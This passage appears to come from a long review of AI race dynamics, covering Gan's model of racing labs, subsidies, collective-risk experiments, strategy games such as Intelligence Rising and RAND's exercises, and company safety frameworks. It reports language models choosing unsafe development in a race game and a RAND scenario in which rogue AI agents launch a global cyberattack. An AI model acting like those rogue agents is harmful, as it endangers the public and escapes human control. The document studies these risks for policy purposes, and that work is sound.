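| | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
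|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly bans capability research, and it also sets the most profitable speed for the labs. Each lab's expected discounted profit is more than three times as high under the rule as in the race. This fits a remark that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, made to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). He said that companies calling for regulation need not be public-spirited, because common constraints relieve them of the pressure to keep pace.

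A rule that can delay AI by only a year does much less. The best such rule allows 7.7 percent for research, lengthens the takeoff to 30 months and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. That figure may be more relevant for a rule covering only American labs, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

### Dividing the blame between the prize and the externality

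The risk of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall by 63 points, from 75 to 12 percent. By this measure, competition for the prize accounts for 91 percent of the gap.

The contest accounts for less of the gap if the hazard externality is removed first. Making each lab count all the danger it adds lowers the risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it by the last 27 points, which is 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

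The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds acts as if every private reason to hurry, including the prize, were three times as strong. Removing either force therefore undoes most of the damage done by both. Removing one alone eliminates 63 points and removing the other alone eliminates 42, which add up to far more than the 69 points to be explained. The 91 percent figure is only the share of those 69 points that abolishing the contest would eliminate. It isn't the share of the danger that the contest causes by itself, and the averaged figure is only a convention for splitting a joint effect.

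Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% danger at full speed | 25% danger at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Compute for research under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Value of a month at racing speed | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| How much of the gap the contest explains if it goes first | 91% | 69% |
| How much it explains if the externality goes first | 39% | 20% |
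| Average | 65% | 44% |

Judging by the model's other results, the common rule would lengthen the takeoff to about 48 months at the lower risk. The hazard externality explains slightly more of the gap than the contest does.

### The contest as a residual

Gan assumes the labs' speed, so his results don't show that labs which know the danger is 75 percent will still race through in 18 months. He starts from labs that spend half their compute on capability research and calculates how much arriving early must improve their chances for this to be their best choice. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75 of the 8.25 points, and he attributes the rest to the contest.

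The calculation would therefore attribute anything else that makes real labs hurry to the prize and count it in the contest's share. A lab might race because it trusts its own precautions more than its rivals', because it wants AI to cure diseases sooner, or because it doesn't really believe the 75 percent. Gan acknowledges that his target speed largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle.

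The 25 percent case shows that this method gives only a loose estimate of the contest's strength. Gan again assumes that the labs put half their compute into research, and refits the contest to that speed. Since a month of delay is now worth much less, a far weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only about 1.1, instead of 2.5. Yet the reward for being early depends on customers and competitors, and there is no obvious reason why it should shrink when AI turns out to be less dangerous. If the contest had kept its original strength, the labs would have gone faster than the assumed speed. Within this model, then, believing in a greater danger does slow the labs down, but the results don't show this because the contest is refitted to the same speed each time.

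For some beliefs and takeoffs, no contest fits the assumed speed. If the danger at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality alone push labs past the assumed speed. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are of overall risk, and the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher, but many people who take the danger seriously may still fall outside the range the model covers.

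The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff spreads the same 75 percent over fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and going faster has its own safety benefit. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spent half their compute on research would do better to either stop almost completely or go as fast as possible. Published medians from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model range from 9 to 18 months, so some of them are below this limit.

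Gan can avoid this by keeping the contest at the strength he fitted to an 18-month takeoff. Labs facing a nine-month takeoff then put all their compute into capability research, except the 5 percent for safety, and finish in seven months with a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest first still closes about 91 percent of the gap. That percentage is fairly stable across his other checks, except when the danger is lower, but the speed of the race is much less stable. If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would spend 8 percent on research instead of 50, take 29 months and face a 49 percent risk. The model is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how fast real labs will go.

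### More labs

More teams usually meant more danger in the 2013 model, and the same is true here. The table holds the prize and each lab's business and compute constant.

| Racing labs | Hurdle per month | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

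A single lab would face the same hurdle as under the common rule. With each additional lab, every lab counts a smaller fraction of the danger it adds and has one more rival to take the prize from.

These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, which isolates how that number affects incentives. If every new lab added its own danger, labs might slow down as others joined, because each would count a constant part of the danger and the prize would be spread over more rivals. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rises as labs join.

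Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result without fitting their model to a forecast. In their model, splitting the industry's fixed resources among more firms speeds up the race and makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives, whereas in Gan's model each new lab brings its own compute. These setups differ enough that their agreement adds some confidence, though both assume that labs care about little except winning.

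According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government project that entered the race but put safety ahead of speed could make private competitors more cautious in the Chicago model. The number of labs therefore matters less if some of them aren't trying to win.

### One lab that holds back

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs commits to a slower pace and the other two choose their best responses.

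| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three were bound to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one lab's restraint achieves 27 to 30 percent of what a common rule would. Most of that comes from reducing the restrained lab's own third of the hazard. The rivals also slow down a little, because with one competitor nearly out of the race, each has almost an even chance of the prize and gains less from going faster. But their hurdle falls only from 8.3 to about 7.6 percent.

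When one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps anyway. With four labs, the prize must be more than eight times what each keeps anyway. Below those levels, rivals speed up instead.

This result is less hopeful than the Chicago model, in which competitors should slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. Rivals also slow down in all three of Gan's examples, so the two models don't strictly conflict, but in his model the response is too weak to have much effect.

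A voluntary promise by all three labs would not hold either. At the speed of the common rule, another month of delay is worth 0.25 percent, so a lab with a hurdle of 8.25 percent would speed up again. But the labs in this model choose their speed once and can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can react, and find that at some levels of hazard rivals keep to a safe pace without a rule. Gan's result on voluntary promises is best read as applying to labs that can't see what the others are doing or can't respond in time.

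### Publishing everything

The model contains one way to slow the race without limiting anyone's speed, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. All the labs then advance together, so none can improve its chance of the prize by working harder. Each lab's research also advances the shared technology and its danger in the same proportion as it brings forward the lab's own profits. The lab therefore weighs the danger against discounting just as the common rule would, and the industry slows to the same 0.06 percent.

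In the 2013 model, openness could make matters worse because teams learned how close their rivals were, but in this model there is no lead to learn about.

Gan lists three ways in which real publication would fall short. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it publishes. A lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed that research up. Foreign rivals can also read the findings, a possibility the model leaves out. This last problem is the most serious, because a country that required its labs to publish would be giving its research away to competitors that published nothing.

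The AI Futures Project uses the same reasoning in a narrower proposal. It would require companies to spend a minimum share of compute, perhaps 25 percent, on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would then fund it alone and share the benefit with its competitors. The group also warns that if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their most advanced code out of the safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

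### Audits that leave speed free

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for companies to adopt safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if such audits raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs would also speed up, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

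He also considers audits that make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and the labs didn't change speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements he tries, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. This is risk compensation again, and it is only partial, as in Modeling Cooperation's version. A fall of 20 points would be worth having, even if a common rule would do far more.

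The labs' response is probably exaggerated. They put 25 percent of their compute into safety and 75 percent into capability research, which leaves none for customers. They lose no income by doing this because the model gives them none from customers during the takeoff. A real company with revenue to protect and bills to pay would have less room to speed up. The missing income is also why Gan has to fix the safety share. If labs could choose it, they would move all their customers' compute into safety, since they would lose no income by doing so.

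### Compute prices and subsidies

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a race in which each lab chooses how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' total performance. The winner gets 1, and every lab loses d if there is a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria by computer and checked their claims over many combinations of parameter values, so their results are unproved patterns in the model.

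They ask whether making compute more expensive would make AI safer. The answer depends on how quickly safety gets harder as systems get better. Let α measure how strongly safety responds to compute spent on it and β how strongly performance responds. Let θ be the percentage by which the odds of a safe outcome fall when performance rises by 1 percent. Between identical players, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only if

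θ > α/β.

If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Starting from a 50 percent chance of a safe outcome, doubling every player's spending on both safety and performance lowers that chance to about 46 percent when θ is 1.5 and raises it to about 54 percent when θ is 0.5. In the first case, cheap compute is dangerous because the added performance increases risk more than the added safety work reduces it. In the second, a higher price would deprive safety research of useful compute.

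Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find another reason that the effect of resources on safety can change sign. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but this effect reverses once there are so many firms that AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda, a co-author, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Neither model supports a general rule that less compute reduces danger.

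Subsidizing a single developer also has mixed effects. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This result assumes a fixed prize. If better performance were valuable in itself, the winner would have a reason to keep improving performance. A small subsidy can backfire, since it may intensify the race without deciding the winner.

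Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the developer that worries more about safety works when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, because helping such a rival would be worse. If the two differ only moderately in how hard they think safety is, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely.

The result is more surprising when the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. For many parameter values, subsidising the less worried developer is then safer. A subsidy to the worried developer leads its rival to cut corners to keep up, and the worried developer may be unable to make up for the lost safety. A subsidy to the less worried developer eases its pressure to cut corners, while the worried developer gives up less of its own safety to compete.

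## How people behave in experiments and strategy exercises with a known shared danger

The labs in these models always choose their best response to each other. Researchers can test whether people do the same by putting them in a simplified version of the problem, telling them the odds of disaster, and paying them according to the outcome. Most of these experiments are about climate change, and only a few are about AI.

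### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues designed an experiment that many researchers have since copied, described in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group had to collect €120 by the end. If it succeeded, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it failed, the players lost their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start.

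The table shows how many groups reached the target at each probability of loss. The last two columns are simple arithmetic from the rules.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Groups that succeeded | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Each player expects if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

Players showed more restraint when the danger was greater. The failures at 10 percent risk are unsurprising, because players who cared only about money did better by keeping it and taking the chance. At 50 percent, they gained nothing on average by paying. Success was clearly worth the cost only at 90 percent, and even then half the groups failed, most of them narrowly.

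When the risk of loss was 90 percent, players needed little trust in each other for paying to be worthwhile. Suppose each player decides at the start whether to pay €20 or nothing, and the group fails if anyone pays nothing. A player who pays gets €20 if the other five also pay and expects €2 if any of them doesn't, while a player who pays nothing expects €4. Paying is therefore better if the chance that all five others will pay is above about 11 percent, or about 64 percent for each of them if they choose independently. As in the stag hunt, players who all want the safe outcome can miss it because they doubt each other.

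They also had a reason to hold back and let others pay. If one player paid nothing, the other five could still reach the target by paying €24 each. They would keep €16 each, which is much better than an expected €4, and the free rider would keep the full €40. But if several players waited for the others to make up the difference, the group could miss the target.

Restraint should be easier in this game than in an AI race, because no player could win a prize by letting the group fail and nobody had to fear domination by a rival. But a player could lose at most €40, and people might be more careful if their lives were at risk.

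Real-world players also have unequal resources. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90 percent version and compared it with groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Poorer participants contributed a larger share of their money than richer participants.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen, even when the players came from different cultures. Determined free riders ignored these messages, but more cooperative players kept contributing after the group had fallen behind. Such communication may be enough when generous players can cover for selfish ones, which is much harder in a two-player AI race.

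### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people behave when they are unsure how bad a disaster would be or what threshold would trigger it. Players who knew the threshold almost always avoided crossing it, even if they did not know how much they would lose, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

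An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions by up to 20 units, at a cost of 1 per unit, and each loses 50 if there is a disaster. Everyone knows that total cuts of 100 units will prevent it. If the other nine countries have cut 90 units, the tenth can pay 10 to avoid losing 50, so it does. If the loss could instead be anything from 25 to 75, with an average of 50, a country that decides by the average loss makes the same choice.

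If the loss is again 50 but the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, each extra unit within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That unit costs the country making the cut 1 but is worth only 0.5 to it, so every country does best by cutting nothing. Disaster is then certain, and each country loses 50, although cuts of 15 each would have prevented it. Barrett and Dannenberg describe this as turning the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

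Cooperation becomes possible again if scientists narrow the range of cuts that might be needed to avert disaster. Suppose the amount needed lies between 90 and 110 units, and disaster would cost each country 50. Each extra unit within that range lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to the country making the cut and costs it 1. The benefit to that country exceeds its cost whenever the range is less than 50 units wide.

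A worse disaster can have the same effect. If the range is still 50 to 150 but each country would lose 500, each unit cut is worth 5 to the country that cuts it. The countries then face a coordination problem with two equilibria, one where each cuts 15 units and one where none cuts anything. So the experiment does not show that uncertainty about the threshold always defeats cooperation, and its results may apply less to extinction than to moderate losses.

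*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews the experiments that followed and reports the same pattern. Groups coordinate well when they know the threshold, but disaster is almost certain when they don't. An uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, though possibly not enough to prevent disaster.

AI developers are closer to the uncertain case. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safety threshold is, but nobody knows where it is for real systems. Two companies could agree that crossing it would be a catastrophe and still keep developing, because neither can tell whether another month of work would cross it. Tests that locate the threshold more precisely could therefore encourage restraint more than further evidence of how bad the catastrophe would be.

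### People racing for a prize

Experiments on AI races are rare. The most direct test with human subjects is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and had them play in pairs as rival technology companies. Each player first had to pass a comprehension test.

In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on there was a 20 percent chance that it would end, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

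A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The loser kept their earnings from the rounds and faced no setback, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

The next table, calculated from the rules for an average race, gives the points a player can expect if both players stick to one choice throughout.

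| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both always Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At a 10 percent risk, the players would rather race. At 60 and 90 percent, the table describes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching its rival's choice. To play Safe, a player needs to be about 68 percent confident that its rival will do the same when the risk is 60 percent, but only about 3 percent confident when the risk is 90 percent. If people reasoned this way, the 60 and 90 percent groups should have behaved very differently.

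Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. People chose Unsafe more often at 10 percent, with a small to moderate effect. One figure caption in the paper reverses this comparison, but the tables and regressions agree with each other. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people behaved in the first two, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned from the start. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict who would play Unsafe.

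People may race even when they take the danger seriously, because the rules let a player win by playing Unsafe only once. Suppose both players choose Safe in all nine rounds, except that one plays Unsafe once. That player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, this move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. When the maximum is 60 percent, the chance of a setback is about 7 percent. The two groups therefore had much more similar incentives to play Unsafe than the 60 and 90 percent maximums suggest, and in both, as in the 2013 model, a small cut in safety could decide who won.

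Players responded much more clearly to each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if a rival had just done so. This fits the stag hunt and suggests how a race could spread from one careless developer to the rest.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. After a round in which both had played Safe, being a step ahead lowered a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead made them slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, and that the patterns don't prove cause and effect.

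The setbacks in this experiment are also private, the kind of loss that deters people in Tan's model, but people still played Unsafe in more than half of the first five rounds. A closer test of an AI race would offer a prize to the winner and make any disaster ruin both players. Fernández Domingos and Han list their use of private risk as a limitation and suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next.

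### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. In the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. Most of the models played in a narrow, repetitive way, while people's strategies varied widely.

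A low rate of Unsafe play doesn't show that a model understood the danger. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules of the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and worked out expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. In one version of the game, it never chose Unsafe at any of the three risk levels, so its caution did not depend on the risk. The larger models did not take this test and may understand the game better.

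Wording also changed the results. When Pham and colleagues gave players a card showing the consequences of each choice, Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the margins of error overlap. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when in the lead. This fell to 6 percent when the prompt described the company's executive as cautious and rose to 63 percent when it described the executive as a risk-taker. Since a sentence in the prompt can change a model's behaviour this much, these agents are poor substitutes for executives or governments.

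### Intelligence Rising

Strategy exercises are less controlled than experiments, but their roles are more realistic. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, they choose up to two policy actions and divide their AI research between capabilities and safety. They can negotiate openly or act in secret. Each team has its own victory conditions, but in some disasters everyone loses. At the end, a dice roll helps determine whether the most advanced AI is safe.

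Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training for such work. The players therefore knew about the risk, and many took it seriously.

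Players in strategy games about AI development usually raced despite the shared danger. When research was public, the teams playing companies almost always competed to advance as fast as they could. They lectured governments on the importance of safety while neglecting it themselves, then rushed to catch up on safety research just before the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay deployment, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

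Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were uncommon. When teams reached one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. This resembles the repeated RAND game, in which a promise is worth less as AGI gets closer. In quite a few games, the second-place team attacked the leading team to stop it from deploying its AI, as Katzke and Futerman feared.

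Good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between the two governments. Some teams paused before reaching AGI, which often prevented a catastrophe and gave them time to check that their systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think players did best when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Even then, a dice roll usually decided whether the AI was safe.

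Players' concerns tended to shift during the game from privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms to catastrophe. In almost every game, at least one team began to champion safety, sometimes halfway through, though this did not guarantee a good ending. Governments that acted firmly on safety early sometimes moved on to other goals. Running the games convinced the facilitators that informing powerful people is not enough and that those people's incentives also have to change.

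The facilitators became less worried about who won. They came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement protecting each country's independence, no matter which one built advanced AI first. In the models' terms, such an agreement lowers enmity. Like the windfall clause, it would be hard to enforce against the winner.

None of this measures how often real leaders would race. The same three people designed the game, ran it, interpreted players' freely chosen actions and then wrote up what they remembered. They had completed reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also speeds up AI progress and is designed so that companies outpace governments that don't plan ahead, which makes one of its main findings partly an assumption. Because the game has a final turn, a team that delays may never get to deploy its AI, which makes delay less attractive than in real life.

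The refusal to delay is still informative, because a team had no money or lives at stake and its members would have lost little by being careful. But the lack of real stakes may also have encouraged players to take risks, since an imaginary catastrophe hurts nobody and a dramatic ending can be more fun than a cautious one.

### RAND's simulated White House

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises explore how a government might make decisions. According to RAND, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the president. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present possible responses, and the group recommends what to do.

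Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed it had already achieved AGI and asked for government support.

Participants who thought falling behind China was the greater threat recommended speeding up American AI or holding back China's. Those who gave more weight to the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. The two-player models predict this split when players disagree about how bad a disaster would be compared with defeat.

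A second disagreement was over whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Participants who thought so favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures and risking a crisis with China. They also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether such an advantage was real.

Two Moonshots tests something slightly different from the games with known odds, because its participants argued about the danger, among other things. They had to judge whether China could meet its deadline, whether the company's claim was true, and what "AGI" meant. They also acted only for the United States, so no Chinese team could accept an offer or cheat on a deal.

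Other exercises in the series begin after something has gone wrong. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which was run four times, rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the Viral Uplift scenario, 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts across ten exercises faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). These participants were responding to a visible emergency, whereas a government deciding whether to slow an AI race must act before the disaster happens.

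RAND's Rich Girven describes the sessions as a growing body of evidence on how people reason about AGI under deep uncertainty. Open-ended discussion is an advantage for studying that reasoning. But to test whether stronger evidence of danger makes officials more willing to hold back, researchers would have to give otherwise identical groups different estimates of the risk, as Milinski and colleagues did with their players.

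## What developers and governments that acknowledge the risk have done

Since 2023, several leaders of the top AI companies have said publicly that they might help cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, including them. They could also lose their businesses, whereas participants in the experiments and strategy exercises had little or nothing to lose. The leaders' conduct since then is therefore the nearest thing to a real test of whether people who believe in the risk hold back.

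### What the heads of the companies say they believe

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, declares that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories from the field. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

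The Center, a non-profit, wanted the statement to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe dangers seriously. Abraham and colleagues call for the same common knowledge between countries. After May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei each knew that the other two had publicly accepted the danger. But the statement contains no probability, and in the two-player games a 5 percent risk and a 20 percent risk can lead to very different behaviour.

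Some company leaders have separately given estimates of the risk, which are much less precise. Amodei said in 2023 that the chance of something going wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be 10 to 25 percent, and in September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Musk has usually said 10 or 20 percent. Altman and Hassabis have given no figure.

In the LessWrong game, a leader who really believes the risk is 25 percent, and who considers disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, should hold back if he thinks there is at least a 33 percent chance that his rival will too. These figures cover different kinds of disaster, and nobody has said how much of the 25 percent would come from one careful developer working alone, so they don't show which game the companies are in. But for the more worried leaders, whether to hold back seems to depend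 heavily on how much they trust their rivals.

### Why they build anyway

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely.

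Amodei has personal reasons to value AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago. Someone with these hopes might prefer a careful race to a permanent halt even if every rival stopped too, which would make the choice between building and not building a deadlock. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined it, and presumes that the answer is no.

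The choice between full speed and a slower pace is different. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he would like all the companies to take that time together. So he seems to want joint restraint in this game but not in the other, and people arguing about "a pause" can easily confuse the two.

Amodei also rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, like a throw of dice, because the probability depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems. His view is closer to the 2013 model, where teams choose their safety levels, than to the games with a single q. He bases Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy on this view. Under the strategy, a careful company publishes its methods and attracts the best staff, and competitors copy it to keep up. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies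 they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which would be Tan's saviour premium. But he concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger replies that Anthropic's example draws competitors into a race towards safety and a race towards superintelligence, and that the first does not justify the second if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

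Amodei wrote in September that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

OpenAI puts less weight on who wins. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favour competition in which many companies can succeed over a race with one winner. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Taken literally, this means they rank a disaster far below not building, as in a stag hunt with a very high D. They keep building because they think control is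 achievable, and they also consider it a matter of national security.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, cited nuclear weapons as an example of successful cooperation. People who argue that developers build technologies even when they believe the risk is catastrophic cite a different example from nuclear history, the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

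In July 1942 Edward Teller suggested to a small group of physicists, whom Robert Oppenheimer had brought together in Berkeley, that a fission bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released heat faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who was in charge of much of the research. Hans Bethe calculated that the hot gas would lose energy by radiation too quickly for the reaction to sustain itself.

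Work on the bomb continued alongside the calculations. The United States exploded the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, before Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculations in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

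Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck, in an interview she published in 1959, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. He said the calculations put it slightly below that. He also said that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to run a real risk of ending humanity. Bethe rejected the figure in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible rather than just unlikely.

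If Compton remembered correctly, his limit was a three-in-a-million risk of disaster. A player with that limit in the LessWrong game would consider disaster about 330,000 times as bad as victory is good. Some AI leaders accept a 10 percent risk, more than 30,000 times his limit.

The case therefore only weakly supports the claim that believers race. The physicists continued a project that some of them thought might destroy the world, and they didn't halt it while Bethe and others checked the danger. But by the time of the test they estimated that the risk was almost zero, and they were no longer racing anyone, since Germany had surrendered in May 1945. The case better illustrates how belief in a danger can lead people to investigate it. This is much easier when the danger follows from known physics, and nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence.

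### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have published frameworks that set out which precautions a dangerous capability requires. Several contain an exception for careless competitors.

OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to state that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that such a release had happened, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

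Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some precautions to the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer takes them, and warned that its own adoption "may depend on" whether others did the same. Anthropic's October 2024 policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a dangerous threshold without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Tan's players reason the same way when they expect a rival to deploy regardless.

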